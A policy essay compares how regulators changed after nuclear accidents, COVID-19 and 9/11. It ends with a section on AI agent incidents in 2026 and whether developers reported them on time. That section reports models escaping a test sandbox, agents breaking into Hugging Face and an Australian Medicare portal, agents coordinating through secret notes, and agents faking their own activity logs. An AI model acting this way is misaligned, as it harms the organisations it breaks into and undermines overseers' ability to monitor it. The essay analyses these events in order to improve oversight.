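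Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, created after Fukushima, has shown some independence. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, its first such refusal. Critics point to a 2023 law on reactor lifetimes. Parliament had limited reactors to 40 years of operation with one extension of up to 20, but the law stopped counting most time spent shut down and gave the economy ministry the decision on extensions. Four of the authority's commissioners accepted the change and the geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it. A citizens' group had already disclosed that the authority's staff had discussed the issue privately with the ministry before the commissioners took it up. The authority still decides whether an old reactor is safe, but the ministry that promotes nuclear power has regained part of the decision on whether it can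 keep running, eleven years after losing it.

Another gap is that the authority sets guidelines for emergencies but doesn't approve evacuation plans, which are mostly left to local governments. In 2021 a court barred a reactor at Tokai from operating because the evacuation plans for people living nearby were inadequate.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Institution | What happened | When | Outcome |
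|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, United States | Kept its job and gained stricter rules and a stronger chairman | 1979–80 | Strengthened |
| INPO, United States | Utilities created it | December 1979 | New body |
| IAEA's role in accidents | Voluntary guidelines became treaties | September 1986 | Strengthened |
| NISA, Japan | Parliament abolished it and gave its work to an independent authority | September 2012 | Body discarded, function strengthened |
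| SPEEDI forecasts, Japan | The new authority stopped using them for evacuations | 2014 | Discarded |

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does not belong in the table because ministers announced it in February 2011, before Fukushima. It opened on 1 April, three weeks after the accident.

The Kemeny Commission criticized the NRC almost as severely as NAIIC criticized NISA, but only NISA was abolished, so the severity of the criticism does not fully explain the different outcomes. Fukushima did far more harm than Three Mile Island, and the available remedies also differed. Japan could still separate its regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with the United States as a model, whereas Congress had already separated regulation from promotion before Three Mile Island. An agency may be more likely to survive a disaster if its design has no obvious flaw left for politicians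 to correct.

Existing drafts explain the speed of the two treaties better than they explain any other outcome. INPO had no draft to work from, yet it opened within nine months of Three Mile Island, probably because a few dozen executives could agree to create it without a legislature.

It also matters whether investigators would have to blame themselves. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor and employed its designers, operators and inspectors. In August 1986 its delegation in Vienna put most of the blame on the operators, and a court later sentenced the plant's director to ten years. Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power when inserted, but the IAEA's expert group did not revise its account to give the design more weight until 1992. The Kemeny and NAIIC inquiries worked outside the agencies they criticised, and each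 identified the regulator's faults within little more than a year.

Nuclear utilities set up self-policing bodies because an accident at one company hurts the others, but this shared exposure isn't enough to make the bodies effective. Japanese utilities were as exposed to each other's failures as American ones, and they had an INPO-style institute from 2005, but the institute did not get TEPCO to prepare for the tsunami. The American institute was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom, while the Japanese institute was backed by NISA, a weaker regulator.

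## Health rules in COVID-19 and surveillance law after 11 September 2001

The International Health Regulations are the public health counterpart of the 1986 nuclear notification treaty. They bind almost every country and are meant to make governments report dangerous outbreaks quickly. Governments agreed the current version in 2005, after the respiratory disease SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries, and COVID-19 was its hardest test. The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested American surveillance law, which since 1978 has required a special court to approve wiretaps inside the United States for foreign intelligence. After the attacks, the president secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to wiretap without that approval.

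### The design of the health regulations

When a country's health authorities learn of an urgent outbreak, they have 48 hours to assess it. If it might be an international emergency, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours. They must report an event if it meets two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread abroad, or it could well lead to limits on travel or trade. They must always report SARS, smallpox, polio and new types of influenza.

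WHO can also ask the government to verify reports from other sources, including newspapers. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing a committee of experts. The affected country may put its case to the committee.

WHO's advice during an emergency, including its advice on travel, is not binding. A country may go further, but if its measures seriously disrupt international traffic, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. Governments are reluctant to report an outbreak if others will respond by closing their borders, so the International Health Regulations try to keep the response in proportion. The regulations contain no penalties, and WHO cannot send investigators into a country without its consent.

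### January to March 2020

In late December 2019 doctors in Wuhan noticed clusters of unusual pneumonia and sent samples to laboratories, which found signs of a new virus resembling SARS. The city's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states requested, is the most detailed official reconstruction of what followed. The table compares the review's chronology with the duties in the regulations, and uses other accounts for the entry on travel.

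| Duty | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notify WHO | WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from Taiwan's health authorities, a disease-alert website and a public bulletin in Wuhan; Chinese officials first briefed it on 3 January | Disputed |
| Answer WHO's questions | WHO asked for information on 1 January and formal verification on 3 January, the day of the briefing | Met, on the formal request |
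| Keep WHO informed | A Wuhan laboratory had almost the whole genome on 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January | Late |
| Alert other countries | WHO alerted all governments on 5 January | Met |
| Declare an emergency | WHO's committee split on 22–23 January; the declaration came on 30 January | A week late, in the panel's view |
| Justify strict travel limits | Dozens of countries restricted travel from China, and many gave WHO no reasons | Widely ignored |

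Whether China met the duty to notify depends on when the three-day period began. If it began with the Wuhan notices, it ended on 2 January, a day before the first briefing. If it began when the national authorities sent experts to the city on 31 December, the briefing was just in time. In a June 2020 white paper, the Chinese government defended its openness and said its regular reports to WHO began on 3 January.

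The later delays are harder to defend. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, although there were signs of this by the end of December. The Associated Press reported in June 2020, from recordings of internal meetings, that WHO officials had complained privately about waiting for Chinese data while praising China in public. They had a reason, since WHO depended on the government's goodwill for data and for permission to visit Wuhan, where its first team arrived on 20 January.

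The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) praised Wuhan's doctors and called WHO's early alert rapid. It was harshest on the International Health Regulations, which it said "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". WHO had warned that the virus might spread between people, but the regulations guided it to base its advice on the balance of existing evidence. The panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume such spread until shown otherwise. In its summary, the panel called the alert system "too slow — and too meek".

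The most damaging failure was delay, which broke no rule. When WHO declared the emergency, it knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and its committee thought countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Most governments waited, and by 11 March, when WHO started to call the outbreak a pandemic, there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and thought that governments had underestimated the threat and that waiting had seemed less costly than acting. The declaration was the strongest warning WHO could give, but it did not oblige any government to act. The word "pandemic", which seems to have influenced governments more, did not appear in the regulations.

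By contrast, some countries that disregarded the WHO committee's advice not to restrict travel did well. New Zealand closed its border to most travellers in March 2020 and had few deaths in the pandemic's first two years. The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that acted early fared much better. Early border closure usually came with testing, tracing and isolation, however, so its separate effect is hard to measure. A group of international lawyers argued in *The Lancet* in February 2020 that many of the restrictions were unlawful. Such restrictions may also discourage countries from reporting the next outbreak. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travel from southern Africa within days, and South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for good science.

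### What governments changed afterwards

In June 2024 WHO's member states amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of member states to promote compliance. The amendments came into force in September 2025. The United States had proposed a compliance committee in 2022, under President Biden. In January 2025 President Trump gave a year's notice that the country would leave WHO, and in July his administration rejected the amendments. The committee is explicitly non-punitive, and governments that report late still face no sanction.

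The second reform is a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted on 20 May 2025. As of December 2026 it does not yet bind any country, although WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return.

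Negotiators missed their first target for the annex, the Assembly of May 2026. After talks in September, they still had not agreed on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do when it finds one, or which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush, but one of the treaty's architects disagreed, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

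Chatham House calls the response to COVID-19 "improvised" and concludes that it produced little or no durable international architecture. It blames a weakened WHO without powers of enforcement, disputes over the virus's origin, political attacks on experts, and governments that put their own supply of vaccines first. The conclusion is fair to the pandemic treaty so far but a little harsh on the amended regulations, which are in force. Governments agreed the nuclear notification treaty much faster after Chernobyl, partly because they only had to share information, whereas under the pandemic annex they have to divide up valuable medical products.

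### Public health bodies at home

Countries hit by SARS in 2003 entered the pandemic with clear chains of command and central agencies built after that epidemic, and the Independent Panel thought these had helped. Britain and the United States had also prepared and rehearsed for a pandemic, but their arrangements fared badly.

Public Health England, an agency of the health ministry, opened in 2013. In August 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that he would abolish it. Critics blamed the agency for the slow growth of testing. Its defenders replied that it had developed an early test and that mass testing had always been the ministry's responsibility. Richard Murray, head of the health think tank the King's Fund, said that the agency seemed to have been found guilty without a trial. It closed in October 2021. A new UK Health Security Agency took over its work on infectious diseases,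 together with the much larger national testing service, while its work on areas such as obesity and smoking went mainly to an office inside the ministry. The government had abolished the agency but, at least at first, strengthened its emergency function, while the rest of its work lost the limited independence from ministers that an agency has.

The United States weakened its pandemic preparations before COVID-19 arrived. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama set up a directorate for global health security in the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. In 2016 the council's staff also wrote a 69-page playbook of questions for officials to ask and decisions to make at each stage of an outbreak. In 2018, under President Trump, the council dissolved the directorate and moved its staff and duties to other teams. Beth Cameron, who had led it, argued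 in March 2020 that this had slowed the response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged team, answered that the expertise had stayed and that the council had grown too large. When the news site Politico revealed the playbook that month, officials said that newer plans had replaced it. Nobody can show that the old directorate would have made the president act sooner. But the playbook called for early decisions on things such as protective equipment, and the government made many of them late.

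President Biden restored the directorate in 2021, and in December 2022 Congress created a White House pandemic office by statute. The statute protected the office's legal existence, as Carpenter and Lewis's estimates would suggest, but it did not protect the staff. Almost all of them had left by mid-2025, according to press reports.

### The surveillance court and the secret programme

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate inquiry had exposed decades of spying on American activists and politicians. Before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, officials must normally satisfy a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what they must submit, including a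 sworn statement of the facts and a plan for limiting what they collect about Americans. The judge hears only the government's side. Officials who deliberately wiretap without legal authority can go to prison for up to five years.

The law also let the attorney general approve an urgent wiretap immediately and apply to the court within 24 hours, a limit Congress extended to 72 hours in December 2001. After a declaration of war, the president could wiretap without court approval for 15 days, long enough to ask Congress for new powers.

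Days after the attacks of 11 September, the director of the CIA asked Michael Hayden, the head of the NSA, whether his agency could do more. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority, then described what would be useful and technically possible. This became the basis of the President's Surveillance Program, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies. From October 2001 the NSA intercepted communications into and out of the United States without court orders if one party seemed to belong to al-Qaeda or a related group. Other parts of the programme collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet use in bulk.

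The president had to renew the programme about every 45 days. For each renewal the CIA, and later a counterterrorism centre, wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, which some staff came to call a "scary memo". If a draft did not make a compelling case, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more. No CIA director ever refused to sign an assessment, so the time limit did little to end the programme and gave officials a regular occasion to justify it.

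The legal advice came from one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo. A page that the department's inspector general released after years of redaction (DOJ OIG, 2016) shows Yoo recognised that the programme could be taken to violate FISA's civil and criminal sanctions. He argued that FISA, to the extent that it prohibited the programme, unconstitutionally restricted the president. He did not mention FISA's clause on declared wars, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. Of the FISA court's judges, only the presiding judge knew of the programme, and only from January 2002.

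Yoo's successors found the omission and other faults. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify the programme. Two White House officials went to the hospital where the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was recovering from surgery, but Ashcroft sided with Comey. The president renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel's signature. The first effective check on the programme came when Comey and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, prepared to resign, and within a week the president agreed to drop the parts they objected to.

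*The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. The Justice Department's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006) called it "lawful in all respects". It argued, as did the department's shorter *The NSA Program to Detect and Prevent Terrorist Attacks* (2006), that the president had the authority as commander-in-chief and that Congress had confirmed this authority by authorising force after the attacks. Many lawyers rejected this argument, and FAS's *Justice Dept Issues White Paper on NSA Surveillance* described the white paper's main assertions as "widely disputed".

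The practical defence was stronger than the legal one. Alberto Gonzales, by then attorney general, told the Senate that the programme supplied the early warning the country had lacked on 10 September (Gonzales, 2006). Senior CIA officials thought FISA's paperwork was too slow, and the law predated the internet. Hayden believed the programme would almost certainly have led the NSA to two of the hijackers. Gonzales also said members of Congress had warned that a bill to change FISA would probably fail and might expose the programme. However, the FISA court had refused almost no applications since 1978, and Congress rewrote much of surveillance law within weeks of the attacks. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the programme had been useful in some investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

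### From bypassed to repurposed

In January 2007 a judge of the surveillance court approved a version of the wiretapping, and the president let the secret programme lapse. That spring another judge interpreted the law more narrowly, and the administration turned to Congress. The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the government target people it reasonably believed to be abroad without a court order for each. It expired after six months, and in July 2008 Congress passed a longer-lasting replacement, known as Section 702. The 2008 law also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help to the NSA.

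Section 702 gave the court the much broader job of reviewing the rules for a whole programme of surveillance of foreign targets, though it still approved individual wiretaps inside the country. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted their procedures for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and searching the results. If the court found the procedures lawful, it approved them for up to a year, and the agencies then chose the targets themselves. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The new power to intercept international communications was wider than the one the president had used in his secret wiretapping programme.

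This fits Higgs's ratchet better than the Federal Reserve's emergency lending does. Congress could have punished the bypass or restored the old rule, but it made most of the practice lawful and brought the court back to supervise it. Supporters can reasonably call that a repair, because the agencies now had to follow written procedures, answer to a judge and report regularly to Congress. Critics point to Americans' messages, which the NSA collects when Americans communicate with a foreign target. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, says the government uses the law to spy on Americans and has abused it widely. *Section 702*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, answers that officials need no warrant to read what the government already lawfully holds, and that the court has agreed four times.

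Later reforms had some effect. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after it had tightened its internal rules and Congress had written them into law in 2024. But Congress could not agree on whether to require warrants, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continued because the court had approved another year in March, and approvals already in force last until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Brennan Center puts the expiry date at 17 March 2027. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, according to officials, over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on the power.

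In November supporters were trying to renew the power before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, among those pressing for it. In June two Republican Senate committee chairmen had asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Depending on its terms, such an order could bring back surveillance on the president's authority alone, though this time the chairmen made their request in a letter that became public.

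### What each rule lacked

| | Health regulations of 2005 | Surveillance law of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction | None | Prison and civil damages, but the Justice Department would have had to prosecute a programme it had approved |
| Verification | WHO can ask questions but cannot inspect | The court sees only what the government brings to it |
| Clause for speed | Short deadlines for reporting, but only one level of alarm | Urgent wiretaps before applying to the court; 15 days after a declaration of war |
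| Breach | Mostly in the open | Secret for four years |
| Outcome | Kept, and modestly strengthened | Bypassed, then repurposed |

The surveillance law, FISA, had a sanction and a clause for urgent cases, and officials still bypassed it. Such a clause can let an honest official act quickly and lawfully, but only in the ways it covers. FISA's clause let officials start one wiretap at a time, while the NSA wanted to follow many suspects at once and collect records in bulk. Congress had also left the executive to enforce the sanction. Private lawsuits might have enforced the law instead, but secrecy blocked them. A federal judge ruled the wiretapping unlawful in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them.

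Breaches of the health regulations were much easier to see than breaches of surveillance law. WHO knew which countries had closed their borders, and within eighteen months an independent panel had published a chronology of who had told whom what. This publicity did not lead to penalties, because so many governments had ignored the travel rules that few had any interest in enforcing them. But it helped governments debate the regulations' faults and correct one of them, the single level of alarm. Americans could not have a similar debate about surveillance until a newspaper revealed the NSA's programme, which the agency had by then relied on for four years.

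## The AI incidents of 2026 and whether they were reported on time

Outsiders usually cannot see what an AI agent did on somebody else's server. The developer holds most of the records, and in 2026 it often decided whom to tell and when. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had created reporting duties before any major incident, partly to limit that discretion. Those duties faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026.

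### What happened, and how people found out

The first shock of 2026 was a new model's hacking ability, not an accident. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of that ability, giving access only to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a researcher testing an early version challenged it to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further and reached the wider internet. Because the researcher had asked for the escape, the test was at most a near-miss, and only because of the extra step.

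The breach of Hugging Face was different because it had a victim. On 16 July the company announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems within hours. It had detected and stopped the intrusion without help. Days later OpenAI traced the intrusion to models of its own that it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, around 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and 700 of them joined the attack.

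When KQED reported on the breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls. KQED warned that the lack of disclosures from other developers did not mean their models had never done so. Within weeks, Meta disclosed a case too. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in the three companies' own disclosures, all published within five weeks in July and August.

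| Event | When it happened | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Reuters reported it in September |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | The prime minister announced it in September |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | By mid-July | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI then identified its models |
| Anthropic and Meta models reach outside organisations' systems | Disclosed July–August | The companies announced it |
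| OpenAI agents use US government websites in unexpected ways | Disclosed 25 September | OpenAI announced it |

The American government cases seem to have been the mildest. OpenAI said its models had taken publicly available information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). The company found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to accounts. The Education Department case was more serious, because the agents tried to break into the department's website, according to the title of DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026). By November, California was referring to "dozens of recent incidents".

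Several of the other cases probably came to light because Hugging Face detected its own breach. OpenAI found the Medicare entry while searching old records in response to that breach, and without Hugging Face's discovery it might have had no reason to look.

### The Medicare case day by day

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and its statistics portal is separate from patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

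The table uses Australian dates, and its last column shows the time since the agent's entry. The dates for the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency) and for the first request to OpenAI come from the *Guardian*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Day |
|---|---|---|
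| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the entry by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff open the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and notify the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |
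| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Canberra, when it was still 9 September in California. On either country's calendar, that was 29 days after the discovery and 83 days after the entry. Most accounts give one day more because they count from the American dates of the entry (18 June) and the discovery (11 August) to the Australian date of the email. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), for example, gives 30 and 84 days.

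OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for the first 54 days. It says it found the entry in a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and people have little reason to check how an agent succeeded at an ordinary research task. The explanation is still a serious admission, because it means OpenAI was not reliably watching its agents as they worked.

OpenAI's explanation for the next 29 days is weaker. It says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It eventually emailed them five paragraphs and an offer of a briefing. The email went to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws, and staff checked the inbox once a day.

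That address normally receives reports of software flaws, so a security team may have used it out of habit. It was a poor way to tell a government that an AI agent had entered its systems. Stone points out that OpenAI had staff and lobbyists in Australia who already knew how to reach ministers. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before the email arrived. Marles has said he does not know what Altman knew at the time.

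Albanese made the case public at the United Nations in New York. He said no personal information was believed to have been taken (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). In early October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

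The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the "initial timeliness and method of disclosure" inadequate. It also found that the government's own incident procedures worked for deliberate attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel event like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. That helps explain why the news took nine days to get from a departmental inbox to the prime minister's office. The tabled messages show that during this time staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

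### Which deadlines applied

Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report such an event, but California, where OpenAI is based, did. SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, has also required them to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. Reports normally go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services.

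New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, nine days before OpenAI found the Medicare entry. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

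The next table compares the Medicare case with these deadlines. It uses American dates, so the discovery falls on 11 August and the email on 9 September.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Latest date for Medicare | Delay beyond it | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days | 26 August | 14 days | In force, but the event fell outside its definition |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | 14 August | 26 days | Not yet in force |
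| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 16 August | 24 days | In force, but probably did not cover the event |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline if the incident had been reportable, but it probably broke none of these rules. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

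It is less clear whether EU law required a report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and exempts research and testing before a model's release. The agent was internal, and the portal was in Australia. The case for a report is stronger for the German website, because OpenAI's agents acted inside the EU. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes an agent loose on the internet. But hijacking one website might not count as serious harm. Developers' reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the absence of an announcement does not show whether OpenAI filed one.

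### Did the Hugging Face breach count in California?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The Anthropic, Meta and German cases also fell outside the law, according to Mission Local.

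The law's exclusion for safety evaluations is part of the clause on deception and covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's explanation that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR and Redwood found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving the developer's monitors. A lawyer could still argue either way on whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

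The state reached its view before METR and Redwood published, so it was relying mainly on what OpenAI had said. It has not announced a different view since. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the breach, which could establish more of the facts. METR and Redwood could not establish them fully because they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated. OpenAI also limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

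An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face. As far as the public record shows, no AI-specific duty prompted this contact.

### Why the duties reached so little

California's rule had a broad stated purpose. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the bill, includes a finding that timely reports are essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Agents that escape a test and attack another company are clearly an emerging risk. But the rule's definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already killed or injured people, so the Office of Emergency Services could hear nothing about the events leading up to a disaster. The 1986 nuclear notification treaty has a similar gap for accidents with little effect abroad.

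California came close to having a wider rule. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He had an interest in saying so, since he was running for Congress and the governor had rejected his bill, but the bill's wording supports his claim fairly well. The bill would not obviously have covered the Medicare incident, where the increase in risk is harder to show.

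A narrow definition could limit the number of reports. OpenAI's review involves petabytes of logs, according to Stone, and agents may probe many websites without getting in. If each attempt required a report, a small state office would have trouble finding the important ones. This is a reason to sort incidents by severity and require only brief reports for minor ones, but not to leave out an attack in which 700 agents broke into another company.

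A wider definition would have fixed only part of the Medicare delay. All three rules count the deadline from when the developer learns of the incident, so none of them limits how long discovery can take. Discovery took 54 days here, nearly two-thirds of the total time before Australia was notified. A California Assembly analysis of the bill summarised the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. On that reading, OpenAI's report would have been due on 3 July, more than five weeks before it knew that anything had happened. Nobody can report an incident before learning of it, which is a good reason to count from discovery. But a company that monitors its agents badly then gets more time than one that monitors them well, unless another rule requires it to look for incidents.

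The report might also not have reached Australia. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or the organisation that the agent entered. OpenAI could have met California's deadline on 26 August, and Services Australia could still have found out two weeks later from the same email.

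The public would have learned even less, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Keeping a report confidential makes sense while attackers can still exploit the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed, secrecy mainly protects the developer and prevents outsiders from judging how well the rule works.

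The drafters had anticipated OpenAI's main reason for waiting. SB 53 lets a developer file an initial report and amend it later, and the EU code calls for a first report followed by fuller ones. A company under either rule would not need to finish its investigation before reporting. Under the health regulations, governments are likewise expected to notify WHO well before anyone can know the full facts.

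In 2026, almost everything the public learned came from victims, journalists, a prime minister or the companies' own announcements. The reporting duties were more irrelevant than disobeyed. SB 53 was in force throughout and survived the summer with its text unchanged, but it did not do the job its authors had described.

### Proposals to widen the duties

On 22 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It had opposed the law before, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. When it made the request, OpenAI had known about the Medicare entry for 11 days, and it did not tell Australia for another 18. The request may still have been sincere, since a company can want clear rules for everyone and handle its own case badly. But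 the case shows that a company's position on future law is a poor guide to its conduct in the meantime.

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include independent testing, emergency powers and wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

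Australia had no such rule to revive. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Such reporting would cover events like the Medicare entry without requiring proof of injury. The government also plans an AI safety regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*), and legislation is due in 2027. But agreeing to consider a rule is a weak commitment, and the proposals contain neither a reporting rule nor a start date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*).

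The next change with a fixed date is New York's RAISE Act. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its definition of such an incident. If an agent entered another statistics portal in January 2027 and harmed nobody, its developer would probably still not have to report it in either state.

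## Government AI testing bodies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere

Under reporting rules, governments learn about AI failures after they happen. A testing body is supposed to find dangerous abilities earlier, preferably before a company releases the model. Britain and the United States each launched one in early November 2023, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both were small offices inside civilian departments and had "safety" in their names. Neither could force a company to hand over a model.

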